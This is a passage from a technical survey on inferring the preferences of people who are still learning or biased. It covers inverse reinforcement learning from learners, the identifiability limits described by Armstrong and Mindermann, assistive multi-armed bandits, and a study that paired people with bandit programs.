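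Checking the model's predictions may not expose such an error. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time.

It is less clear how accurate a model of the person has to be. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferences fail. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also finds that this can happen, but identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion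 to the error in the model. In its experiments with several kinds of bias, better models of people consistently led to better estimates of what they wanted. So even an imperfect model of how a person learns may well be better than none.

### What behaviour alone can't settle

In the café example, the assistant knew which rule she followed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it can't learn that rule from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

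Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner (a function from rewards to policies) produces π from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one planner produces π for every reward function. Observing more behavior can't show which reward function is the right one, because the result holds even when the observer knows π completely.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some are about as simple as any that fit. One is that she has no preferences and just behaves this way. Another is that her only goal is to do whatever she does, which she achieves perfectly. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of similar complexity in which she wants exactly the opposite and always chooses the action that least helps her get it.

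Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify her biases and their strengths. This is a conjecture, since they have no formal definition of a sensible account. Their results also depend on using a reasonable computer language to measure complexity.

The café example can also be explained in reverse. The woman may like variety, so she moves on after a good visit and gives a café a second chance after a bad one. If so, her four switches mean she had four good visits. Or she may alternate whatever happens, in which case the switches carry no information about quality.

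| How she chooses | What her choices show | Estimate for A and B | Best suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal | three votes for A, two for B | A higher by about 0.2 | A |
| Stays after a good visit, switches after a bad one | four bad visits | 0.25 each | C, at 0.5 |
| Switches after a good visit, stays after a bad one | four good visits | 0.75 each | A or B |
| Alternates whatever happens | nothing about quality | 0.5 each | any |

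An observer cannot tell the second row from the third, no matter how many visits there are. Someone who leaves after bad visits and has a 30 per cent chance of a good visit makes the same pattern of choices as someone who leaves after good visits and has a 70 per cent chance of one.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which an observer is unsure of a player's beliefs as well as her preferences. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence is a sign that he has the better hand. Inspecting the procedure in her head might show an observer whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but the observer would still need to know what each part of the procedure stood for.

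### Extra assumptions and extra data

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", and observation alone can't supply them. Evans and colleagues also make such assumptions, since their model allows for only certain kinds of error.

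For the café example, the modest assumption that people usually go back to places they liked may be enough. The assistant could also ask her, or look at how her choices change as she gains experience. If it saw her leave most of her coffee at A before trying B, that would favour the second row of the table over the third, provided that an unfinished coffee means a bad visit.

Uncertainty can even make preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions on incomplete evidence and weigh one kind of mistake against another. For example, nearly everyone takes an umbrella when rain is certain, but a decision at a 30 per cent chance of rain shows how much someone minds getting wet. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make this trade-off easier to identify, and that an observer can sometimes recover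 it exactly even if the person decides suboptimally. But it studies one-off decisions by people who already know which mistake they mind more.

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a field that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they have arrived at similar mathematics. Rawat and Rust also calculate that, with ten states and three actions, a person's choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers, while her discount factor, rewards and beliefs contain 321 unknowns.

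Researchers use assumptions or more data to identify a person's rewards. They can fix the reward of one action in every state, as in a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, where giving up on the serial is worth zero. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also identify her rewards up to a constant.

Another common assumption is "rational expectations", that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This may be reasonable for drivers on familiar roads. Rawat and Rust report that a model of route preferences inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But the assumption doesn't fit someone new to a neighbourhood, who doesn't yet know how often each café will please her.

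Researchers can instead fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that counts winning the game as 1 and losing it as 0. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers can then infer from where the players serve how likely they think each serve is to help them win. The café inference similarly counts a good visit as 1 and a bad one as 0, assumes a rule for choosing, and infers what she has experienced.

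Rawat and Rust conclude that such inferences always need strong assumptions that are hard to verify, and that there is relatively little work on people who aren't fully rational. In bandit problems, for example, researchers have paid much less attention to inferring what a player has learned or wants than to finding the best way to play, according to *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025).

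But an assistant may not need to know everything about her preferences. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that some quantities are the same for every reward function that fits the observed choices, so an analyst can estimate them without choosing between those functions. Likewise, A and B suit her about equally well in each of the last three rows of the table. The rows differ on whether C would be better, so the assistant still needs an assumption about how she chooses, or more evidence, to decide what to suggest.

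## Inferring rewards from the course of someone's learning

A skilled person mostly repeats what works, so an observer sees little of what she would avoid. A beginner tries things that turn out badly and then does them less often. The way her behaviour changes is evidence of what she finds rewarding, even while most of her choices are still poor.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with a board game. Alice's grandfather teaches the game in Japanese, which her friend Bob doesn't speak, so Bob can only watch as Alice practises until she beats her grandfather. Copying her last games would let Bob play about as well as she does, but if he could infer from her improvements what the game rewards, he might find a strategy that beats both Alice and her grandfather.

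### From two policies to a reward

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. Jacq and colleagues suppose that an observer knows two successive policies, an old one π₁ and an improved one π₂, and wants to infer the reward r(s, a) that explains the improvement. They assume that the learner receives r plus a bonus of α times the entropy of her policy, a measure of how random her choices are. The bonus keeps her exploring.

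Let Q₁(s, a) be the total she can expect, bonuses included, if she takes action a in state s and afterwards behaves as she did under π₁. "Soft policy improvement" is the rule

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a) / α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily optimal rule with β = 1/α, except that she judges each action as if her old habits would follow it. The observer can work backwards from π₂ in three steps:

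1. Taking logarithms gives α ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − α ln Z(s). The left side is something the observer can calculate, and it equals Q₁ apart from a term that depends only on the state.
2. Adding a term f(s) to every Q-value has the same effect as changing the reward to r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)], where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. So α ln π₂ is exactly the Q-function, under π₁, of a reward r̄ of this form.
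3. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Writing that out for r̄, with α ln π₂ as the Q-function, and rearranging gives

r̄(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much her behaviour in the next state differs between π₁ and π₂. The term corrects for her having judged each action by her old policy, π₁.

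The observer therefore learns r only up to the added terms f(s) − γE[f(s′)]. These terms cancel along any path, except the one for the starting state, so r̄ and r have the same best policy. But the terms depend on how actions lead to new states. If that changes, the best policy for r̄ may no longer be best for r, so Bob could play the same game well and still misjudge a variant of it. When the true reward depends only on the state and nothing in the environment is random, the observer can recover r up to a constant.

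Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world. A learner that moved at random scored −19.7, then 0.72 after one soft improvement. Applying the formula to these two policies gave a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the maximum possible.

An observer normally sees actions rather than policies, so in a second test the observer saw 1,000 moves after each update and had to estimate the policies from them. The learners used different methods, but the observer always assumed soft policy improvement.

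| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than three of the learners. It did worse than the Q-learner, but the difference was within the spread between runs. It assumed that α was 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. Since α multiplies the whole formula, this error mainly rescales the recovered reward.

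The results were more uneven for simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Jacq and colleagues scored the observer on a scale where 0 is the performance of the first policy it watched and 1 that of the last. After training on the rewards it had inferred, the observer reached 1.54 with a robot arm (Reacher), 1.40 with a running robot (HalfCheetah) and 1.53 with a four-legged one (Ant). With Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, worse than the beginner it had watched. Jacq and colleagues suspect the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding because Hopper often falls over early in training. An observer could make the same mistake about a human beginner who keeps ending up somewhere she doesn't want to be because she can't yet avoid it.

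### One gradient step

Soft policy improvement describes someone who revises her behaviour in large steps. For a choice between two cafés, where nothing follows the choice, the formula reduces to α ln π₂ and the old policy drops out. She has gone straight to the noisily optimal rule, so the direction in which she moved adds no information about her rewards.

A gradient learner changes its behaviour gradually. Suppose a woman picks café A 80 per cent of the time and café B 20 per cent. We can describe her habits by two numbers called logits, with the probability of each café proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the cafés are worth r_A and r_B to her, her average reward is R = 0.8r_A + 0.2r_B. A small increase in the logit of café i raises this average at the rate πᵢ(rᵢ − R), where πᵢ is the probability that she picks it. A gradient learner changes each logit by ηπᵢ(rᵢ − R), where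 η is the step size, or learning rate.

With η = 1, an observer sees A's share fall to about 74 per cent, which corresponds to logit moves of −0.16 for A and +0.16 for B. Dividing each move by the probability of the choice gives

A: −0.16 / 0.8 = −0.2, and B: 0.16 / 0.2 = +0.8.

These are the values of the cafés relative to her current average, so B is worth 1 more than A. She still picks A about 74 per cent of the time. An observer that assumed soft policy improvement would conclude from this that A is better by α ln(0.744/0.256), or about 1.07α.

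Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, extend this calculation to tasks with many steps. They chose gradient learning partly because Jacq and colleagues' assumption that each policy is better than the last doesn't fit people, who make mistakes and sometimes get worse. A gradient learner can also get worse, for example by taking too large a step.

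Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or effort, with unknown weights θ. Let x be the parameters of the learner's policy (the logits, in the café example). The matrix G records how a small change in each parameter would change the expected total of each feature. Each update then has the form

Δx = ηGθ.

Given several updates, the observer picks the θ that minimises the sum of squared differences between the two sides:

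θ̂ = (Σ η²GᵀG)⁻¹ Σ ηGᵀΔx.

The inverse exists only if the feature weights have linearly independent effects on the updates. In the café example it doesn't exist, because raising the value of both cafés equally leaves the updates unchanged. If we fix A's value at 0, G has one column, (−0.16, +0.16), and the formula gives (0.16² + 0.16²) / (0.16² + 0.16²) = 1 for B's value, as before.

Ramponi and colleagues prove that when the observer estimates G from n recorded attempts at the task per update, the error in θ̂ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Watching more updates reduces only part of the error, and reducing the rest takes better data about each update. If the policies and step sizes are also unknown, the observer fits a policy to the actions seen after each update, then alternates between estimating the step sizes and estimating the weights.

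In their grid world, five areas had different rewards. The observer recovered the weights from a single update when it had enough data to estimate the gradient well, and from several updates when it had only five short attempts per update. The method also worked on learners that used Q-learning or either of the two soft methods. Jacq and colleagues' method failed to recover the weights of a gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the other learners.

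Ramponi and colleagues also found a good reward for Hopper, where the earlier method had failed, and for Reacher, although a robot trained on their Reacher reward learned more slowly. But they gave their method hand-picked features. For Hopper, these were the distance moved and the effort used, so their method had to find only two weights, while the earlier method had to learn a whole neural network. Some of the advantage may have come from those features rather than from the gradient assumption.

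### Too few choices to see a step

An observer needs about 440 choices from before the step and another 440 from after it to tell a share of 80 per cent from one of 74 per cent at two standard errors. Someone who visits one café a day would take well over a year to supply each set, and her habits would have to stay the same in the meantime.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer a learner's reward from only its states and actions while its policy keeps changing. Their method groups consecutive attempts into bundles, treats each bundle as if a single policy had produced it, and fits a neural network to each bundle. A second neural network then learns the reward that best explains how the fitted policies change from bundle to bundle, so nobody has to choose the reward's features in advance. The method assumes that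 the learner follows gradients with a small step size that the observer knows.

A bigger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more. If each bundle contains B attempts of T steps, and successive policies differ by at most ε in any state, Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the fitted policy by

4γ(B − 1)ε / (1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ) / (BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The middle term falls as bundles grow, and the others rise. The bound is of little practical use in their experiment, which has B = 15 and γ = 0.999. The first term alone is then about 56,000ε, and since the error can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound says something only if successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

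The method nevertheless worked on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal in one corner. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 of 5,000 attempts were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most for squares the learner rarely visited. They also depended on the observer's guess at the learner's internal structure, and in one case an oversized network reduced the average reward to 46.9.

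### When she gives something up

In a bandit problem, an observer can infer how much worse an option is than the best one from when a person drops it. Suppose she tries the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls too far behind the best. The longer she keeps an option before dropping it, the closer it must have been to the best.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, use this to measure the gap between options. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T rounds in total, a standard version of the strategy gives each average a margin of doubt C = √(2 ln T / n) after n tries, and drops an option whose average trails the best by 2C. The observer can't see the averages, but it knows they were about 2C apart when she dropped one. If T is 1,000 and she drops a café after 100 tries, her estimate of the gap was about 0.74, compared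 with about 0.37 if she drops it after 400. Guo and colleagues derive a similar estimate for UCB learners, who never drop an option completely, from the last time they switch back from it to the best one.

They also prove that if she is expected to try an option n times, no observer can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating its value. Their own estimates come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. With two options, this lower bound falls as her regret rises. So an observer learns most about her preferences from the exploration that loses her the most reward, and an assistant that helps her settle sooner will have less evidence about the options she gave up.

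The estimates rely on knowing her strategy. Suppose she picks at random for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds and then sticks to whichever option did best. This strategy can be consistent, but nobody can tell from her choices whether the other options were slightly worse or terrible. If the observer knows the kind of strategy but not how cautious she is, it can estimate how far each option falls short of the best only up to a common factor. It could tell that one café's shortfall is twice another's, but not how large either is.

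Guo and colleagues applied the method to tests of battery-charging protocols, in which a UCB algorithm searches for the protocol that makes batteries last longest. They estimated battery lifetimes under the other protocols too, using only the order of the tests, and their errors shrank as the test series grew. An engineer knows which algorithm chose the tests, but people choose partly at random, and Guo and colleagues leave such learners to later work.

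Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learner's strategy. Their example is a film service whose user samples many genres before settling on thrillers. If the service knows only that she is consistent, it can find her favourite but can't measure how much she likes anything else. A user who watches thrillers every night is consistent whether she hates all other films or likes every genre equally. The service can do almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. With rewards between 0 and 1, its guesses lose at most 1 more in total than her choices do.

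The service can learn more if she chooses by the noisily optimal rule and her estimates of what she likes approach the truth fast enough. It can then ignore the order of her choices and infer the value of each genre, up to a constant, as (1/β) times the logarithm of its share of her choices, because early mistakes become a shrinking part of the record. The service's average error falls roughly as 1/√T over T choices if her own average error does, though genres she rarely picks make its estimates worse. The greedy learner who abandoned her standing desk after one bad day doesn't meet this condition, because her estimate for standing never improves.

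### Following beliefs over 25 years

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to infer both what a learner wanted and what she believed at each point. A contextual bandit is a bandit problem whose options have visible features that differ from round to round. In their main case, a liver becomes available in each round, and the options are the patients on the waiting list. The records come from the American organ transplant network and cover patients registered between 1995 and 2020. The model uses eight features of each match, including the patient's age, whether the blood groups are mismatched and whether the patient is on life support.

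In the first version of the model, the value of a match is a weighted sum of its features. Clinicians don't know the true weights, so they start with a probability distribution over them. For each organ, they draw one set of weights from their current beliefs, use it to choose a patient by the noisily optimal rule, observe the result and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The analyst sees the features and the choices, but not how good the clinicians judged each result to be. The algorithm therefore fills in plausible values for these judgments, uses them to improve its estimates of the true weights and the clinicians' initial beliefs, then repeats both steps.

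The second version drops Bayes' rule and assumes only that beliefs change smoothly, with large jumps unlikely, so it doesn't require knowing how clinicians learn. To measure accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues also had simulated clinicians, whose beliefs they knew, choose among real patients. Some of the simulated clinicians learned steadily, some learned everything at once, and one forgot part of what it had learned.

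The inferred path shows which features appeared to matter at each time. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use it to check whether a guideline that promotes two factors has increased the weight on both. But if the weight on age falls over ten years, clinicians may have learned that older patients do better than expected, or they may have come to think that age should count for less. The first version attributes the whole change to learning because it holds the true weights constant, while the second tracks the change without identifying its cause.

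### What the observer has to know already

The gradient method can't separate how strongly someone prefers an option from how fast she learns. Only the product ηθ affects her behaviour, so a woman with strong preferences who learns slowly behaves like one with weak preferences who learns fast. If the step size in the café example was 0.1, B is worth 10 more than A, and if it was 2, B is worth 0.5 more. Ramponi and colleagues estimate the step sizes along with the weights, but this fixes only their relative sizes, and they normalise the weights before judging the result. An assistant that only has to rank cafés doesn't need the absolute sizes, but one that has to decide whether B is worth a ten-minute walk in the rain does.

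Assuming the wrong learning rule can also change the inferred ranking. Suppose she picks café A 65 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 5 per cent, and her logits move by −0.09, +0.06 and +0.03. If she is a gradient learner with a step size of 1, dividing these changes by the shares gives −0.14, +0.2 and +0.6, so C is the best. Under another standard rule, which adds each option's reward directly to its logit however often she picks it, B is the best. The same record would also fit someone with the opposite rewards who moved towards what she liked least. Preferences are therefore hard to separate from the learning process, just as they are from the decision process.

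It is an open question how well any of these rules describes people. Ramponi and colleagues cite some evidence that human learning resembles gradient methods, but the learners in their experiments, and in those of Jacq, Sivakumar and Guo and their colleagues, were all computer programs. An observer who assumed gradient learning would misread the woman who chose cafés by win-stay-lose-shift. She enjoyed A more often than B, but her share of visits to A settled at 53 per cent. In a gradient learner, that would mean she liked both equally. A real person also reacts to the few visits she has made rather than to the true averages, so one burnt coffee can push her away from the better café.

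An assistant that acts while it watches may also cause the changes in behaviour it is trying to interpret. Suppose it lists B first in her café app, and this alone raises B's share from 20 to 26 per cent. The gradient formula still implies that B is worth 1 more, which gives the assistant a reason to keep B at the top. The observers in these papers only watch, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave an observer that can act through the learner to future work. The assistant could list the cafés in random order in some weeks and use only the choices from those weeks. That would remove the direct effect of the list, but if months of going to B have made her like it more, her choices will favour B in the random weeks too.

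## The assistive bandit: helping a person who learns by trying

An assistant that both watches and acts can decide what a person gets to try. If a woman gives up on standing desks after one bad day, it can set one up for her again. It can't feel what she feels, so it has to infer how the second day went from what she asks for next.

Chan and colleagues turned this situation into a game, the assistive multi-armed bandit. Chance fixes the average rewards of N arms at the start, and neither player knows them. Each round has three steps:

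1. The person suggests an arm, based on all the earlier pulls and their rewards.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, either the same one or another.
3. She sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The pair's regret depends only on the arms the robot pulls, so a bad suggestion from the person adds no regret if the robot ignores it. Her only advantage over the robot is that she experiences the rewards. Because θ never changes, an arm the robot picks can teach her about what she likes but can't change it.

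The robot learns about θ only through her, so the pair can't do better than the best single player of an ordinary bandit, who both pulls the arms and sees the rewards.

### The price of not knowing yet

Chan and colleagues first consider a person who already knows θ. Suppose her suggestions on different days are independent, and she suggests arm i with probability fᵢ and the best arm with a higher probability f*. The robot simply pulls whichever arm she has suggested most often. The chance that a worse arm leads the count falls exponentially as suggestions accumulate, so the expected regret over all time is at most

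Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², where the sum is over the worse arms.

For example, suppose a woman is comfortable on 80 per cent of days at a standing desk and 60 per cent of days by the window. She knows this but still asks for the window on 30 per cent of days, at random. Alone, she loses 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 comfortable days per day, or 60 over 1,000 days. With the robot, she loses at most 0.2 / (√0.7 − √0.3)², or about 2.4 comfortable days, however long she works there.

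If the person has to learn θ from experience, no robot can keep the pair's regret from growing at least logarithmically over time. The same limit applies to a bandit player who sees the rewards herself. Logarithmic growth is slow, and the regret only doubles between day 100 and day 10,000. But it never stops, because an option's poor record may always be bad luck, so someone has to keep trying it.

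### Exploring on her behalf

A robot that sees no rewards can't judge which arm is better. Chan and colleagues prove that it can still make the human-robot pair consistent if the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot pulls each arm on a schedule that continues forever but takes up a shrinking share of the rounds. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm she has suggested most often.

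This helps the greedy learner who had one bad day standing and never went back. Suppose the robot picks the desk itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between the two. After about four more standing days at the true success rate, her average for standing is 0.64, above the window's 0.6, so she starts asking for the standing desk. Once these requests outnumber her earlier ones for the window, the robot gives her the standing desk on every unscheduled day. Over 10,000 days, the robot picks the desk on only 100. She spends 50 of those at the window, which gives her about ten fewer comfortable days than standing would have.

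The schedule gives her enough experience of every arm for her averages to approach the true values. Following her most frequent suggestion then filters out her random ones. But consistency doesn't limit how long the pair may take to settle on the best arm.

### When copying her goes wrong

Without the schedule, a robot that pulls her most frequent suggestion is consistent when paired with anyone who suggests the best arm most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot can fail permanently with a greedy learner. Their proof uses a choice between an arm whose value she knows and one whose value she doesn't.

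Suppose a woman knows she enjoys half the coffees she drinks at home. A new café would please her on 70 per cent of mornings, but her first visit goes badly, so the next morning she asks for coffee at home. If the robot breaks ties by following her latest request, it makes the coffee. She learns nothing new from this and asks for the same thing the day after. The first visit has a 30 per cent chance of going badly, and if she then gets stuck at home, she enjoys on average one fewer coffee every five days.

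A purely greedy learner would have got stuck even without a robot, so the robot has only failed to help her. But it can harm someone who experiments. Suppose she asks for the café at random on one morning in twenty. Without the robot, she would eventually find out how good it is. The copying robot treats those requests as slips and makes coffee at home, so she never gets her second visit.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

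Win-stay-lose-shift does badly on its own, but a person who uses it can do as well as the best bandit player with help from the right robot. Suppose each reward is either good or bad, and she applies the rule to whichever arm the robot has just pulled. She then suggests the same arm if the reward was good and a different one if it was bad, so the robot can infer every reward from her suggestions and use the best bandit strategy.

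For example, suppose she asks for A, the robot pulls C, and she then asks for B. The robot learns that C gave a bad reward this time and learns nothing about B, which she picked at random. It may well pull C again if C has usually given good rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that an even stranger rule would work equally well, in which she suggests one particular arm after every good reward and another after every bad one.

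The robot has to know which rule she follows, and as the café example showed, it can't learn that from her choices alone. She also has to keep following the rule while the robot repeatedly overrides her. A person who found that her requests had so little effect might well change how she made them.

Win-stay-lose-shift works because it reveals so much. Chan and colleagues use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, to set a limit for every strategy. If the robot's chance of pulling a wrong arm in round t is at most f, her suggestions up to that round must carry at least

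(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that comes to 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits. The suggestions must carry at least as much information about the rewards she has experienced, because she has no other source. The robot therefore has to make sure that she samples the arms. If it always pulls the arm that currently looks best, it can't keep regret logarithmic.

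This is why a better learner can be harder to help. She may have a good idea of which arm is best but choose so unpredictably that the robot can't tell.

### Five simulated learners

The robot's best strategy is hard to compute exactly because the robot would need probabilities for her beliefs, which are themselves probabilities for θ. Chan and colleagues instead used trial and error with simulated people to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from round to round. Training used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network's only inputs were the suggestions and pulls.

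Each game had four arms and 50 rounds. A reward was 0 or 1, and every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. The simulated people used five learning strategies:

- ε-greedy, with a random pick 10 per cent of the time.
- Win-stay-lose-shift.
- Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- Upper credible limit (UCL), which favours arms that could still turn out well, with some randomness. Researchers have used it as a model of how people play bandits.
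- The Gittins index, which is the best possible strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

For comparison, a sixth simulated person knew θ and chose the best arm except for a 10 per cent chance of picking at random.

In the first experiment, the robot only watched five choices and estimated the four success rates using Bayes' rule. Its score was the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true rates. A robot that had watched nothing would score 0.

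| How she learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| UCL | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For three of the five learners, the robot that ignored the person's learning was worse informed after watching than before. But the correct model didn't help much with Thompson sampling or UCL, whose choices are so random that five of them reveal little. Watching someone who already knew θ gave a score of 1.55.

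Next, Chan and colleagues let the robots act. A robot with the correct model significantly reduced the regret of every learner except the one using the Gittins index, which left almost nothing to improve. With assistance, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. They attribute the remaining difference to the approximate training method.

They also paired each robot with people it hadn't trained with. The table gives the average change in the number of good rounds, out of 50, compared with leaving the person alone. The columns show the strategy the robot assumed.

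| How she actually chooses | Already knows | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | UCL | Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | −3.95 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −1.97 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | −0.19 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 |
| UCL | 1.28 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gittins index | −1.50 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 |
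| Already knows | 1.46 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 |

The ε-greedy learner gained 2.13 good rounds with a robot that had the correct model and lost 3.95 with a robot that assumed she already knew θ. The second robot probably harmed her the same way as the one that kept making coffee at home, by overriding the experiments she needed. Of the five learners, only UCL did better with a robot that made this assumption than alone.

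How much the robot helps also depends on which learning strategy it assumes she uses. The table has 20 pairings in which the robot assumed the wrong one. It did better than a robot that assumed she already knew what she wanted in 16 of them, but better than no robot at all in only nine. The safest assumption was ε-greedy, which helped all four learners who had room to improve. A robot trained for the Gittins index harmed everyone except the UCL learner, perhaps because it had learned to rely on suggestions that were nearly always good.

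The experiments also supported the information limit. Across several variants of these strategies, assisted regret was lower when the learner's first five suggestions contained more information about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Less random learners were generally easier to help. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also rely on predictability in their algorithms for people who do know their preferences. In those algorithms, the person rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant can keep up.

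### Explore, observe, exploit

In a variant of the game, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls an arm itself or lets her choose, so it sees her choice only when it gives up control of the round. The trained robots played in three phases. They began by pulling all the arms about equally often, which gave her experience of each. Next they let her choose and watched what she favoured. For the remaining rounds, they pulled the arm they took to be her favourite.

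The first phase appeared only when the robot had trained with a learner. The robot has no reason to demonstrate the arms to someone who knows θ. It can't see the rewards, so it learns nothing directly from pulling the arms. It benefits only later, when the learner makes better-informed choices.

Win-stay-lose-shift had less of an advantage in this variant because the game carries out every choice the person makes, so switching arms only to report a bad result may put her on a worse one. The same was true when the two players took turns. Turn-taking also forces the robot to act early, when it knows little, and the person to act late, when a random choice wastes a round. In both variants, a robot that ignored her learning was nearly always worse than no robot.

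### Pairing people with programs

The simulated learners kept to one strategy regardless of what the robot did, but people may not. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied 52 people playing slot-machine games with six arms and 30 pulls, where each pull gave between 0 and 4 points. In each round, a participant named an arm, saw which arm a program suggested, and then made her final choice. The program could only make suggestions, but unlike the robot in Chan and colleagues' game, it could observe the points.

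The participants had an average regret of 23 when they played alone, the same as a program that used UCB. A modified version of UCB, which reduces its exploration to nothing by the last pull, had a regret of 22. Two ε-greedy programs did much worse, with a regret of 36 for the one that picked at random 10 per cent of the time and 40 for the one that did so 90 per cent of the time.

People working with the modified UCB program did better than they or the program did alone. People working with ordinary UCB did worse than they did alone, even though the program was as good as they were. The two programs' scores differed by only one point when they played alone, but their teams' scores differed by six. The 10 per cent greedy program scored 13 points lower than ordinary UCB when each played alone, but was about as good a partner.

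In the follow-up tests that Pandya and colleagues list, every significant difference involves the team with the 90 per cent random program. The evidence that a bad partner is worse than a good one is therefore stronger than the evidence that an equal partner does harm.

Participants immediately switched to the program's choice only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. When people played alone, they took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose an arm that the modified UCB program would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. If an assistant counted only immediate acceptances, its advice would appear to have almost no effect.

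Pandya and colleagues also sorted the participants by how they explored when alone. One group of 21 tried nearly every arm and then settled on one or two, much as the modified UCB program does. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate, which resembles the 10 per cent greedy program. In the first group, 57 per cent had their best score with the modified UCB program, compared with 16 per cent in the second. The figures for the greedy program were 7 per cent in the first group and 39 per cent in the second.

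This suggests that people benefit from a partner that explores as they do. But the researchers sorted participants by hand after seeing their play. The second group's average regret was also about the same with either program, because those who did better with the modified UCB program did so by a wider margin than those who did better with the other.

The participants were learning how many points each machine gave, and they saw the number on the screen. But someone learning whether she likes Romanian food, an example from Pandya and colleagues, has to judge for herself how good each meal was. The study does show that a learner's strategy depends on the advice she gets, whereas the robots in Chan and colleagues' experiments had trained with people whose strategies never changed.

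### Correcting a bias

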